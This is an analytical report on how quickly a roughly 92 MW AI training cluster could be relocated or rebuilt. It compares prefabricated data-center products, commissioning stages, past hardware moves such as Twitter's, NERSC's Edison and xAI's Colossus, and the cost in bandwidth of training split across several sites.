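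According to NVIDIA (2026), prefabrication saves time because factory and site work happen in parallel. Factory workers install the racks, cables and pipes, then test the loaded container as one unit, while crews at the site build the foundations and bring in power and outside connections. When the container arrives, the crews still have to connect it to the site's power, cooling and network (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days*, 2026).

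The owner of the reference cluster couldn't move its racks straight into a standard DSX POD, because the container takes 800-volt direct current and GB200 racks run on alternating current. NVIDIA's partners can adapt the electrical and cooling systems, but Bontigui and colleagues say customization can add about eight weeks to a modular order.

Crusoe's Spark is a similar product with a capacity of roughly 1 MW. Crusoe installed four at a Nevada site of the battery recycler Redwood Materials, next to a 12 MW local power system, and later announced an expansion to 24. The reference cluster would need about four times as many. IEEE Spectrum gives a timescale of about six months for a 576-accelerator pod from Duos, another American supplier.

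With larger blocks, a site needs fewer units. Vertiv's OneCore comes in 12.5 MW pods, and the former bitcoin miner Hut 8 is using it for a 704 MW project in Corpus Christi, Texas. Fluidstack, which builds data centers for AI companies, announced a competing product, Blackbird, in November 2026. ServerNews' *400 МВт за полгода* (2026) describes Blackbird's basic unit as a compute area of about 10.5 MW with four rows of racks. A separate electrical skid lowers incoming power from 35,000 volts to 480 or 415 volts. Blackbird has a steel frame, insulated panels and a roof on columns, so it is closer to a building kit than to a container.

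| Product | Size of one unit | Units for the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DSX POD | 7 racks, 504 accelerators | 100 |
| Crusoe Spark | About 1 MW | 100 to 116 |
| Duos pod | 576 accelerators | 87 |
| Fluidstack Blackbird | About 10.5 MW | 9 |
| Vertiv OneCore | 12.5 MW | 8 |

Where the supplier gives only a power rating, the table assumes 132 kW per rack. The higher number for Spark applies if its 1 MW also has to power the cooling. Fewer than 100 new DSX PODs could match the cluster's computing power, because their Vera Rubin accelerators are faster than the GB200 generation.

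Containerized data centers need far more land than their racks occupy. Vertiv's MegaMod, a 1 MW block, measures up to about 26.5 by 24 meters because cooling and power equipment surrounds the racks. A hundred blocks of that size would cover about 64,000 square meters, or nine soccer fields, not counting roads and outdoor cooling.

The containers also have to be connected so that they work as one machine. If the factory installs the lower two tiers of switches in each DSX POD, a full-capacity network still needs about 500 links from each container to the top tier, or 50,000 in all. These make up a third of the network's links and are the longest ones, and crews can't install them until they know where each container will stand.

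### Amazon's Project Houdini

Amazon still uses a building but prefabricates what goes inside. In its method, Project Houdini, large skids arrive with racks, power distribution, cabling, lighting, and fire and security systems already installed. Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026) reports, based on internal documents that Business Insider obtained, that this cuts the work from roughly 15 weeks to two or three. Amazon expected the system to be ready in August 2026, and by late July it had early deployments in Texas and in South Bend, Indiana.

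The two or three weeks cover only a small part of the project. Bontigui and colleagues report that Amazon aims to go from the start of construction to the first server room in about 25 weeks, with the rest of the building coming later.

Reports also differ on how much labor Houdini saves. Shopifreaks gives up to 50,000 electrician hours per data center, while Bontigui and colleagues give more than 50,000 per module. The lower claim is more plausible. Bontigui and colleagues' estimates for a conventional build imply at least 3,600 electrician hours per megawatt, so 50,000 hours would cover up to 14 MW, or about 100 NVL72 racks. A Houdini skid is about 45 feet (14 meters) long, which fits a single row of about 20 racks. The higher claim makes sense only if "module" means a whole room of several skids.

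### Meta's tents

Meta has gone furthest in simplifying the building itself. At its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, it puts servers in long tents of waterproof fabric on an aluminum frame. Fast Company Middle East quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying he didn't want to spend four years putting up concrete buildings. According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), the tents use prefabricated power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators.

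Each tent covers about 125,000 square feet (11,600 square meters). Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the site's computing load rises from 368 to 471 MW when four tents begin operating, an increase of about 26 MW per tent. The reference cluster would therefore need four tents.

Sources disagree on how quickly Meta's tents went up. *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*, from Tom's Hardware, says they take three months to build. It relies on the founder of Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Citing city permits, Cleanview dates the start of five tents to between April and June 2026, but satellite images contradict those dates. Epoch AI saw one finished roof in October 2025 and five in the same group by January 2026, and Bontigui and colleagues counted eight tents standing by April. Land clearing for the northern group began around June 2025, so Cleanview's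 dates may be one year too late.

The images also show how long a tent can stand before it does any computing:

| Date of image | Five northern tents | Four southern tents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Land clearing begins | |
| October 2025 | One roof complete | |
| January 2026 | All five roofs complete | Power or cooling equipment partly installed |
| May 2026 | Roofed | Structurally complete but not running |
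| August 2026 | Apparently finished, waiting for power | Running |

After they were roofed, the northern tents went at least seven months without a working power supply because their gas plant wasn't running. Epoch AI expected the tents to start operating by the end of November 2026, about 18 months after land clearing began. That is still faster than the two to three years Meta needed for its first five permanent buildings on the site. But the three-month figure covers only the structure, and an owner who already has a suitable warehouse would gain nothing from a tent.

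### A schedule for a whole site

To check the suppliers' claims, Bontigui and colleagues modeled an American hall with 50 MW of liquid-cooled AI hardware, a little over half the size of the reference cluster. They divide construction into four stages:

| Stage | Conventional build | Effect of prefabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Groundworks | 4 to 6 months | Very little |
| Structure and roof | 2.5 to 4.5 months | Factory-made parts go up faster |
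| Mechanical and electrical work | 7 to 11 months | Much of it moves to the factory |
| Commissioning | 3 to 8 months | Some tests move to the factory |

A conventional data center hall takes 18 to 24 months from groundbreaking until it is ready for computers. Using prefabricated skids only for power and cooling shortens this to about 17 months. A fully modular building takes 12 to 18 months. Containers and all-in-one blocks can take about 12 months, and some suppliers now promise less.

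These totals exclude permits, which add 12 to 13 months in the model and can't overlap with construction. A private owner therefore needs 24 to 30 months for a modular building, including permits. A government that exempted its own project from permitting would avoid most of that delay.

The model is only a rough guide. In a separate comparison, the same article gives 16.7 months for a conventional hall and 13 months for one with factory-built power modules. The 13-month figure is shorter than its estimate of 17 months for power and cooling skids together. The two comparisons probably start at different points or count different work. The broad saving of seven to nine months is more useful than any single total.

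Prefabrication saves limited time because it barely shortens groundworks, which average about five months, or commissioning, which averages about four and a half. Even if crews received and connected every module within a day of the foundations being ready, the project would take more than nine months unless some of the testing overlapped with delivery.

A relocated cluster may avoid some of this. A site with level ground and suitable foundations could save about five months, cutting a container project from 12 months to perhaps seven. If the site also had tested power and cooling, only delivery, connection and bring-up would remain. NVIDIA assumes roughly this situation in its 14-day claim, so that claim and the 12-month estimate can both be true.

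### How much work the factory takes over

The mechanical and electrical work inside a conventional AI hall takes about 12,000 hours of site labor per megawatt. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that moving this work to a factory cuts site labor by about 63 percent, to 4,500 hours. The hours for licensed electricians, who are especially scarce, fall by about 85 percent.

For the reference cluster's 92 MW, this means:

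conventional: 92 × 12,000 = about 1.1 million hours

prefabricated: 92 × 4,500 = about 414,000 hours

Over six months of ordinary working weeks, the conventional job would need an average of about 1,060 workers on site and the prefabricated one about 400. Both jobs would take much more labor than moving the racks. Packing all 695 racks whole takes about 12,000 person-hours, the same as the conventional mechanical and electrical work for one megawatt.

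Prefabrication moves work to a factory, where it can proceed while other crews prepare the site. The factory also doesn't lose days to bad weather, and it can hire electricians in a city instead of bringing them to a remote site. Total capital costs fall by only about 8 percent, from $14.6 million to $13.5 million per megawatt, so for most buyers the main reason to pay for modules is speed.

### Testing the finished site

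Commissioning checks that the power and cooling work before expensive computers depend on them. A factory can test a power module on its own, but it can't test how the module behaves with the site's electricity supply, generators and batteries. Developers told Bontigui and colleagues that this is the biggest gap in the modular method. The industry divides the tests into levels:

| Level | Location | What engineers do |
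|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factory | Run each unit on its own |
| 2 | Site | Inspect it after delivery and installation |
| 3 | Site | Switch on each system separately and check its controls |
| 4 | Site | Test whether each system performs as designed |
| 5 | Site | Run everything together and simulate failures |

Level 3 is usually the bottleneck at a large site. Each power distribution unit has dozens or hundreds of data points, such as temperatures, currents and alarms. Engineers have to check that each point is wired, addressed and named correctly, and that it reaches the building's control system. With hundreds of distribution units, a simple labeling mistake can take a long time to find.

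At level 5, engineers cut a power feed, stop a pump or black out the whole building to see whether the backup systems take over. They can only do this once all the parts are in place.

Owners can shorten the sequence without skipping it. Crews can take early modules through levels 2 to 4 while later ones are still in transit. Some large operators also check controls at the factory, but they repeat some tests after transport. The site's own batteries and power equipment can replace some rented test loads, so fewer have to be brought in and removed.

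A training cluster may also need less testing than a cloud data center. If it has no backup generators, as in Meta's tents, engineers don't have to check that generators start and take over the load. They still have to test the battery supply for the pumps.

An owner in a hurry can skip tests. Bontigui and colleagues say some six-to-nine-month schedules are possible partly because the developer cut commissioning short. Faults that testing would have caught then appear while the computers are running. That may be an acceptable risk for a few racks, but a cooling failure across the reference cluster could damage hardware that the owner can't replace for months.

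### Where suppliers start the clock

Most of the advertised times are believable for the work they describe, but they are misleading as estimates of how long it takes to build a data center.

| Claim | When the clock probably starts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| DSX POD, 14 days | The container reaches a prepared site | The system is ready for use |
| Project Houdini, 2 to 3 weeks | Skids reach a finished building | Servers can go in |
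| Project Houdini, 25 weeks | Construction begins | The first server room is ready |
| Meta's tents, 3 months | Work on the tent begins | The structure is complete |
| Blackbird, 6 months | Groundbreaking | 400 MW of capacity is available |

Percentages are harder to interpret because they cover different parts of a project. Vertiv advertises time savings of up to 85 percent for SmartRun, but only for installing the overhead power lines and the panels that separate hot and cold air. If that work took a month, an 85 percent cut would save less than four weeks of a project lasting a year and a half. Vertiv's 50 percent figure for MegaMod is the saving from putting the module in place instead of building the same thing on site. Schneider's 60 percent applies to power and cooling modules. The model's saving for a full project is 36 percent.

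Fluidstack's claim is the boldest because it covers the most work. The company says Blackbird can supply 400 MW in six months, a reduction of two-thirds or more. However, its website lists building 250 MW within six months of groundbreaking among the challenges it is still working on.

Labor alone doesn't rule out building 400 MW in six months. At 4,500 hours per megawatt, the work would take 1.8 million hours, or about 1,700 people working full time for six months, far fewer than the peak workforce in Abilene. Time is the harder constraint. The data center company QTS needed about 11 months to deliver the building for a 420 MW phase in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, even with a simple steel design. In the model, groundworks for a much smaller hall take four to six months. Building 400 MW in six months would therefore require a site where much of the preparation was already complete, or a faster way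 of preparing ground than any other builder has.

The reference cluster is a quarter of that size, so its owner might come closer. Nine Blackbird units in six months would be less surprising than 38, if the factory had them ready.

### Factory backlogs

Delivery dates depend on when the factory can start. Bontigui and colleagues report that Vertiv's modular products have lead times of more than 12 months, and that suppliers such as Schneider and Siemens have become selective about customers, preferring large projects and setting minimum sizes. A 92 MW order might be large enough, but a buyer who needed a few megawatts at each of several sites would probably have to use a smaller assembler.

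Prefabrication also doesn't remove the need for scarce parts. Vincent (2026) writes in *Beyond Modular* that the new designs shift complexity from the construction site to the factory, and the shortages move with it. A power module contains the same switchgear and transformers as a conventional electrical room. Unless the supplier ordered them earlier, waiting for them will delay the module too.

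Deployment speed also depends on factory output and the number of installation crews. A factory that finishes one container a day needs more than three months to build 100. If connecting each container takes a crew 14 days, ten crews need 20 weeks to connect all 100. Connecting them all in two weeks would require 100 crews and enough cranes, or crews that could each handle several containers at a time.

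Owners can avoid the backlog by buying early. QTS keeps power and cooling equipment in about 7 million square feet (650,000 square meters) of warehouse space in Kansas, so it doesn't have to order everything after a customer signs. A government could similarly store modules with power and cooling equipment installed but no accelerators. They would be expensive to leave idle, but they cost much less than modules full of accelerators.

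### Reliability

Building units in a factory should lead to fewer mistakes than building them on site. Suppliers expect more than 95 percent of inspection points to pass the first time, compared with 60 to 70 percent on a construction site. Each factory worker repeats the same task with fixed instructions, and inspectors can stop a faulty unit before it leaves.

Operators and contractors have nevertheless told Bontigui and colleagues that modular products have reliability problems and haven't met expectations. When a unit fails, a field team has to repair it on site, which can take up all the time saved by building it in a factory. The complaints don't include failure rates, so it is hard to say whether modules are less reliable than ordinary construction or only less reliable than advertised.

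When a cluster is made of identical containers, a single design flaw can affect all of them. If a badly designed pipe joint leaks in one of 100 containers, the same joint may leak in the other 99. Buyers with enough time can run a few units for several months before ordering the rest, but those in a hurry discover such flaws only after installing every unit.

### Moving an installed unit again

Containers seem well suited to a cluster that may have to move more than once, because crews wouldn't have to crate 695 racks or unplug the cables inside each container. They would disconnect each container's power, pipes and outside fiber, prepare the coolant for travel, and lift the container onto a truck.

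A DSX POD is first delivered with its racks inside, which is the best reason to think it could be relocated with them installed. NVIDIA designs the structure to keep the equipment within its limits during both transport and operation. Seven GB200 racks weigh about 9.5 tonnes, which leaves about 12 tonnes for the container and its other equipment within the cargo weight a truck can carry without a permit. Newer racks may be heavier.

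Other units have traveled long distances. The Australian company DXN ships containers from Perth to the United States, and Nautilus floated a data center on a barge 50 miles to the Port of Stockton, California. Together with Aligned's test trip with a 3 MW power module, these journeys suggest that distance is not the main problem. They don't show that a container full of accelerators can run for a year, move again and restart without damage. Connectors wear, and used hardware may react differently to vibration than new hardware.

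Insurance would be harder to get than for single racks, because one accident could destroy all 504 accelerators.

Larger products lose most of this mobility once assembled. A MegaMod travels in sections, so moving it requires dismantling the structure and its connections, then retesting everything. A Blackbird building or a tent full of separate equipment would be no easier to move than an ordinary hall. Even with true containers, the outdoor coolers, main transformers and generators travel separately or stay behind, so the next site needs its own before the containers arrive.

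## What past moves and fast builds show

No company has announced a move as large as the reference cluster's, so the estimates so far rest on manuals, suppliers' figures and arithmetic, but parts of them can be checked against real events. Twitter trucked about 700 racks to another state in 2022, a US laboratory moved a supercomputer across town in 2015, and much of the world's bitcoin mining left China in 2021. xAI's first Memphis cluster was a new build, but it shows how fast a company can fill an old factory with accelerators. The speeds range from less than one rack a day to more than 200, mainly because the measured periods start and end at different stages of the work.

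### Twitter's racks

In late 2022, Twitter was paying about $100 million a year for an NTT data center in Sacramento. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter that October, wanted to move the servers to Portland, Oregon, about 580 miles (930 kilometers) away. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally*, describes a vault of about 5,200 racks with 30 computers each. Each rack weighed about 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes), not much less than an NVL72.

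A manager told Musk that a safe move would take six to nine months. The Portland rooms had different power and rack densities and needed upgrading, and Sacramento had to keep serving users in the meantime. Musk gave her 90 days. Just before Christmas, he flew to Sacramento, pried up a floor panel with a pocket knife and unplugged a server himself.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *Moving?*, workers moved about 700 racks for Musk in three days, starting the day after Christmas. His team rolled the racks out without crates and tied them down in the truck with store-bought straps. The movers NTT wanted charged $200 an hour, so Musk's cousin found a firm that charged a tenth of that.

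Twitter's 700 racks weighed about 790 tonnes in total, and the reference cluster's 695 weigh 950 tonnes. Twitter's move is therefore a good test of how fast people can get that much equipment out of a building if they skip most of the precautions. Musk's team didn't crate the racks, and crating and loading account for almost half of the 17 person-hours per rack in the earlier estimate for an NVL72.

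The team took other risks too. An NTT executive warned that parts of the floor could bear only 500 pounds at any one point. Musk replied that a 2,000-pound rack on four wheels puts 500 pounds on each. A 2,500-pound rack would put 625 pounds on each wheel even if the weight were split equally, and about 830 on one wheel under NVIDIA's assumption that a single point can carry a third of a cabinet's weight. The team also learned too late that it should have wiped the users' data before unplugging the machines. Instead, it padlocked the trucks and tracked the servers with Apple AirTags. Musk's cousin said everything reached Portland safely.

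In three days, Musk's team unplugged, loaded and drove away about 13 percent of the racks in the vault. The manager's estimate was for emptying the whole vault, preparing the rooms in Portland and keeping Twitter running throughout, so the three days don't disprove it.

The hard part was keeping Twitter running. The site had a severe outage within days, and Isaacson reports that the servers were unstable for two months. In March 2023, Musk admitted that the shutdown had been a mistake. He said he had believed the other data centers could take over, but Twitter's code contained 70,000 direct references to Sacramento. *Elon Musk reveals the 'biggest crisis' he's faced in his 6 months* (Gordon, 2023) describes an April interview in which Musk called the result "quite catastrophic" and said the company had rushed to restore the functions it lost.

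The move probably doesn't explain every problem in those months. Twitter users couldn't post for a time in February, reportedly because an employee had accidentally deleted files, and the company blamed a March outage on an internal change.

Moving a training cluster carries less of this risk because a training run can stop at a checkpoint and wait, whereas Twitter was trying to serve hundreds of millions of people during its move. But hard-coded references can still cause problems if the job's software expects storage or other machines at their old network addresses.

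### Bitcoin miners leaving China

Bitcoin miners run computers that guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and a correct guess earns new bitcoin. The network's total guessing rate, called the hashrate, is therefore a rough measure of how much mining hardware is running worldwide. It is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second.

In June 2021, the Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reports that the global hashrate fell 38 percent that month, roughly China's share before the crackdown, and had rebounded 20 percent by the end of August. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) dates the lowest point to June 27, at 57 EH/s. On December 21, just under six months later, the hashrate was 194 EH/s, almost back to its level before the ban.

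Some of the machines never moved, so this recovery time doesn't show how long it takes to move a mining industry. China's reported hashrate dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, 22 percent of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have found or built enough new sites in a month, and they think many miners had kept running covertly in China. Miners also continually buy new machines, so part of the recovery came from hardware that had never been in China.

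Growth in the United States is a better guide to how quickly new sites could take machines. The American hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June to 43 EH/s in August. A good mining machine of the time made about 100 trillion guesses per second and drew a little over 3 kilowatts, so the increase was equivalent to adding about 165,000 such machines, drawing more than 500 megawatts, in about two months. The reference cluster needs just over a fifth of that power.

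However, many of the buildings and power connections these miners needed must already have existed or been under construction, because the American hashrate had grown by two-thirds between January and June, before the ban could have had much effect. More than half of American mining ended up in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. The Cambridge researchers suggest that cheap electricity, available hosting space and favorable laws attracted miners to such states.

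Kazakhstan apparently took in a lot of mining hardware within a few months, but it was a less reliable destination. Its share of world mining rose from 8 percent at the end of April to 18 percent in August, and its hashrate peaked in October. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend work. The government also raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered miners.

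Mining machines are also much easier to restart than a training cluster. A typical one weighs around 15 kilograms, so one person can carry it, and its own fans cool it. Each machine guesses independently and needs only an ordinary internet connection to report a success, so an owner can start earning with the first machine while the rest are still on a ship. An NVL72 in a training cluster has none of these advantages.

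### A supercomputer's five weeks offline

The best-documented move of a tightly connected machine is that of Edison, a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California. According to Berkeley Lab, which runs the center, Edison was a Cray system with 30 cabinets and 5,586 compute nodes (individual computers). Its processors shared a fast internal network, and water from the building cooled the air passing through its cabinets, so it resembled an AI cluster far more than a bitcoin mine does.

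In late 2015, NERSC moved its Edison supercomputer from downtown Oakland to a new building in the Berkeley hills, a few miles away. Staff switched Edison off on November 30 and finished the physical move on December 7, and users got it back on January 4, according to *Edison and Cori Status Update* by Jacobsen, Butler and Declerck.

Edison was offline for five weeks, though NERSC (2015) had told users to expect about six. The move itself took only the first week. During the remaining four weeks, which included the Christmas holidays, staff also upgraded one of Edison's file systems and replaced its job-scheduling software. A team that only had to restart the machine might have finished sooner.

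NERSC had prepared well. Its new building was finished, and the first 12 cabinets of its next supercomputer, Cori, arrived there in August so that researchers would have a machine to use during the move. A dedicated 400-gigabit connection let computers at either site read storage at the other, so staff could move the file systems in stages instead of taking everything offline at once. NERSC later said it completed the transfer with "a minimum of downtime."

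After the restart, faults in the new building's power supply still shut Edison down on January 22, January 28 and February 27. The upgraded file system also performed badly, and staff were waiting for a software fix from its supplier, Seagate. The outages show that a new building may need months of use before its power is reliable, even if the computers arrive undamaged.

NERSC's plans for smaller systems suggest that downtime doesn't depend much on size. A cluster shared by several research groups was due to move in February, after Edison. NERSC expected one of the cluster's services to be offline for about three weeks and another for up to a month, nearly as long as the outage it planned for Edison. Whether a machine has five cabinets or 30, staff have to reconnect the storage, configure the network and test the software.

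### What the 122 days of Colossus counted

Musk announced on September 2, 2024, that xAI had brought its Memphis cluster, Colossus, online over the weekend with 100,000 accelerators, and that the job had taken 122 days from start to finish. NVIDIA (2024) says the 122 days covered both the facility and the supercomputer, and that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. xAI had heard estimates of 24 months for the project.

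Counting back 122 days from September 1 gives a start around May 2. That fits xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, whose timeline begins in May 2024, and Epoch AI's estimate that construction started in late April. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, says xAI chose the site only in June, which would make 122 days impossible. But xAI first announced the project in June, so Hetzner may have mistaken the announcement for the decision.

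The other dates in this reconstruction are less certain:

| Date | Event | Days since start |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2, 2024 | Work begins in the former factory | 0 |
| About July 3 | First rack arrives | 62 |
| July 22 | Musk announces that the cluster is live | 81 |
| September 1 | 100,000 accelerators online, according to Musk | 122 |
| Late September | All 100,000 run at the same time | About 145 |
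| About February 2, 2025 | Expansion to 200,000 complete | 276 |

The date for the first rack depends on NVIDIA's 19 days having ended on July 22. If so, xAI spent about half of the 122 days preparing the building before any accelerators arrived. The whole cluster can't have been installed in those 19 days. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI’s Memphis Supercluster has gone live with up to 100,000 Nvidia H100* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the site had about 32,000 accelerators at that point. It also questions whether training had begun, because debugging a new cluster takes time.

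Not all the accelerators were working together on September 1 either. Semafor's *Elon Musk’s new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone with Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that xAI first ran all 100,000 at once in late September. Earlier that month, The Information had reported that Musk might be overstating how many were operating as one cluster. The three-week delay is minor, but it means the full cluster took nearly five months instead of four.

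There is also some doubt about whether it was one cluster. The accelerators occupy four halls of 25,000 each. Lockwood mentions rumors that xAI didn't design the halls to run as a single system, but Musk and NVIDIA both describe a single network. The difference matters for the largest training jobs, though a developer could still do a great deal with four separate clusters.

xAI says it then doubled the cluster in 92 days. This clock is harder to reconcile with the others. xAI also gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale, and 122 plus 92 is only 214. The missing 62 days suggest that the count for the expansion began around the start of November. Yet on October 28, NVIDIA said xAI was already in the process of doubling the cluster. Measured from the announcement of the first 100,000, the second 100,000 took about five months. The final number is uncertain too, since xAI gives both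 200,000 and 180,000 on the same page.

The speed depended on resources xAI already had or could get quickly. It reused an empty factory, so it didn't have to prepare ground or put up a roof. The site could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid in July, and rented turbines and chillers covered most of the early power and cooling. Hetzner reports that xAI also took chips that NVIDIA had already delivered to Tesla, another of Musk's companies. Kennedy, who visited the site during construction and again afterward, attributes the pace to a surge of experts and says suppliers had to put aside petty differences.

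The cluster's rapid swings in power demand strained the installation. Kennedy reports that the team added Tesla batteries to absorb them.

xAI's next site shows how hard it is to compare such claims. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for investors made after SpaceX had acquired xAI, gives 91 days for the first cluster of Colossus 2. It contrasts this with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. A company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors in such a filing, so the number deserves more weight than a social media post. However, SpaceX doesn't give the size of the first cluster or the day the clock started.

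The 91-day count probably didn't start on March 7, 2025, when xAI bought the warehouse. That would put its end on June 6, but a post by Musk cited by Ontiveros and colleagues shows only some racks in place in July, and the turbines still weren't fully connected in early September. Ontiveros and colleagues describe the project as going from nothing to 200 megawatts in six months, compared with 15 months for a project by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. The 200 megawatts refers to cooling capacity on the site, not to running computers. For the reference cluster, which needs about half as much, six months from buying a building is a more useful benchmark than 91 days from an unknown date.

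### Two moves inside AI companies

Companies that run AI hardware do move it, though they publish few details. In October 2025, the cloud provider Hyperstack relocated all the H100 servers in its US-1 region. It warned customers a week ahead that the servers would be off for up to 24 hours, then marked the work complete exactly 24 hours after it began (*US-1 H100s Cluster Relocation*, 2025).

That is the fastest restart of AI servers in any of these cases, but it is hard to interpret because Hyperstack didn't publish the number of servers or their destination. They may have moved only within the same building. The figure of exactly 24 hours could also be the maintenance window Hyperstack had booked rather than the time the move took. At most, the case shows that an operator can move some AI servers and return them to customers in a day if everything is ready at the destination.

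Meta needed to empty data centers to make room for accelerators. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president, on how the company installed 129,000 H100s in five neighboring buildings that were already serving users. Converge Digest dates the cluster to 2023, though Arnold and Bowman's account of Meta's cluster sizes makes 2024 more likely.

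Meta had to remove thousands of racks without causing outages that users would notice. It redesigned its loading docks, built robots to move the 1,000-pound racks and developed packaging that didn't need crates. It also quadrupled the networking inside the buildings, replacing hundreds of meters of fiber, and dug trenches to connect the buildings to each other. Song said all this took "a matter of months."

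Meta needed months to free up occupied space, even though it owned the space and could decide for itself which services to move. A company that has to persuade another tenant to leave would presumably need longer, though a government willing to accept outages could be faster. Meta's investment in docks and packaging suggests that loading had been slowing it down, and that a company expecting to move racks often can make the work much faster.

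### Racks per day

The table converts each case into a daily rate and applies it to the reference cluster's 695 racks. For Colossus, it uses Kennedy's figure of 64 accelerators per rack, so 100,000 accelerators fill 1,563 racks.

| Case and what the clock covers | Hardware | Days | Rate per day | 695 racks at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: unplugging to transport | 700 racks | 3 | 233 racks | 3 days |
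| Edison: switch-off to end of physical move | 30 cabinets | 7 | 4 cabinets | 5 months |
| Edison: switch-off to return to users | 30 cabinets | 35 | 0.9 cabinets | More than 2 years |
| Colossus: first rack to announced finish | 100,000 accelerators | 60 | 26 racks, or 1,670 accelerators | 27 days |
| Colossus: first rack to all running at once | 100,000 accelerators | About 84 | 19 racks, or 1,190 accelerators | 37 days |
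| Colossus: announced finish to expansion complete | 100,000 more accelerators | 154 | 10 racks, or 650 accelerators | 68 days |
| US mining growth, June to August 2021 | About 165,000 machines | About 60 | 2,700 machines | Not comparable |

Twitter's rate is a plausible upper limit on how fast racks can be moved out of a building. The earlier estimate was that 200 workers would need eight or nine days to pack and deliver the whole cluster, and an owner who skipped the crates could probably do it faster. Matching Twitter's three days would be harder, because an NVL72 also has coolant hoses to disconnect. The racks are also worth far more, so rough handling risks a larger loss.

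Edison's rates can't sensibly be scaled up to 695 racks, because much of the five weeks went on work that takes about as long for a large machine as for a small one, such as changing the scheduling software. A cluster with 23 times as many cabinets wouldn't be offline for 23 times as long. The proportion of downtime spent on the physical move does carry over, and for Edison it was a fifth, even with a finished building and months of planning. An owner who can truck the racks in a week should therefore still expect several more weeks before the cluster does useful work.

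Colossus is the best guide to installation because it involved AI accelerators, liquid cooling and a larger network than the reference cluster would need. At xAI's pace from first rack to full operation, the reference cluster would take a little over five weeks. That fits the earlier estimate of two to eight weeks for a site that already has its network parts, although that estimate starts from the last rack's arrival, while xAI's time is measured from the first rack.

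Installing relocated racks could take more or less time than installing xAI's did. The relocated racks would all arrive within a week or two, whereas xAI had to wait for power and perhaps for deliveries, which may have slowed its crews. But xAI was installing new machines. Used ones may arrive with loose cables or damaged connectors, and few owners could get as many engineers from their suppliers as xAI did.

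The mining case is most relevant to finding electricity and least relevant to the machines themselves. It shows that an industry can find hundreds of megawatts in a couple of months if it accepts many different sites, including some with unreliable power. The reference cluster's owner, however, needs about 110 megawatts in one place.

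## Whether many small sites can replace one large one

The reference cluster needs 110 megawatts in one place only if its racks have to stay together. Ten sites with 70 racks each would need about 11 megawatts per site, and 100 containers with seven racks each would need little more than 1 megawatt per container. Far more buildings can supply 11 megawatts than 110, and utilities usually process small requests sooner. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that utilities take more than 55 months to process requests for 200 megawatts or more.

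Splitting a job across many sites slows it down, because the accelerators must exchange data and the lines between sites are far slower than the network inside one. The slowdown is greatest for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and smallest for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. The size of the slowdown also matters for arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would have to rule out large scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centers.

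### Why ordinary training exchanges data at every step

At each training step, the cluster processes a batch of text and calculates a gradient, which lists how much to change each of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers). The usual way to spread this work over many machines is data parallelism, in which several groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and process part of the batch. They average their gradients before starting the next step, so all the copies stay identical. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, large-scale training of this kind depends on a fast network with a fixed layout, identical accelerators, and hardware that rarely fails.

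A gradient has one number for every parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that makes 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits:

16 terabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

If each step takes ten seconds of calculation and the accelerators then wait 160 seconds, they are idle 94 percent of the time. If the sites exchange results only once every 500 steps, with the same wait, the accelerators are idle 3 percent of the time. The table shows the share of time accelerators spend calculating with other lines, assuming they always wait for the exchange to finish.

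| Speed of the line | Time to send 2 terabytes | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 megabits per second | 8.9 hours | Less than 0.1% | 14% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 0.6% | 76% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 6% | 97% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 86% | Nearly 100% |

These figures are for two sites. With more sites, each line has to carry more data, but at most twice as much. The owner of a scattered cluster can therefore either get much faster lines or have the sites exchange results less often.

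### Campuses joined by dedicated fiber

Companies that train frontier models have mostly chosen faster network connections between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) reports that developers had already trained several frontier models across more than one data center by mid-2025. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among neighboring buildings, and that NVIDIA tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Lockwood's *multicluster training* reports that OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, and that Microsoft says its private network between regions can carry up to 400 terabits per second. NVIDIA promotes training across data centers as a way around limits on power, cooling and space.

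Meta has published the most detail on running one job across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has done this with more than 100,000 accelerators since Llama 4. Only the data-parallel traffic, about 11 percent of the total, travels between buildings, over links with a third to an eighth of full capacity. In simulations of a job this size, cutting those links to a quarter of their usual capacity changed the time per step by less than about 10 percent.

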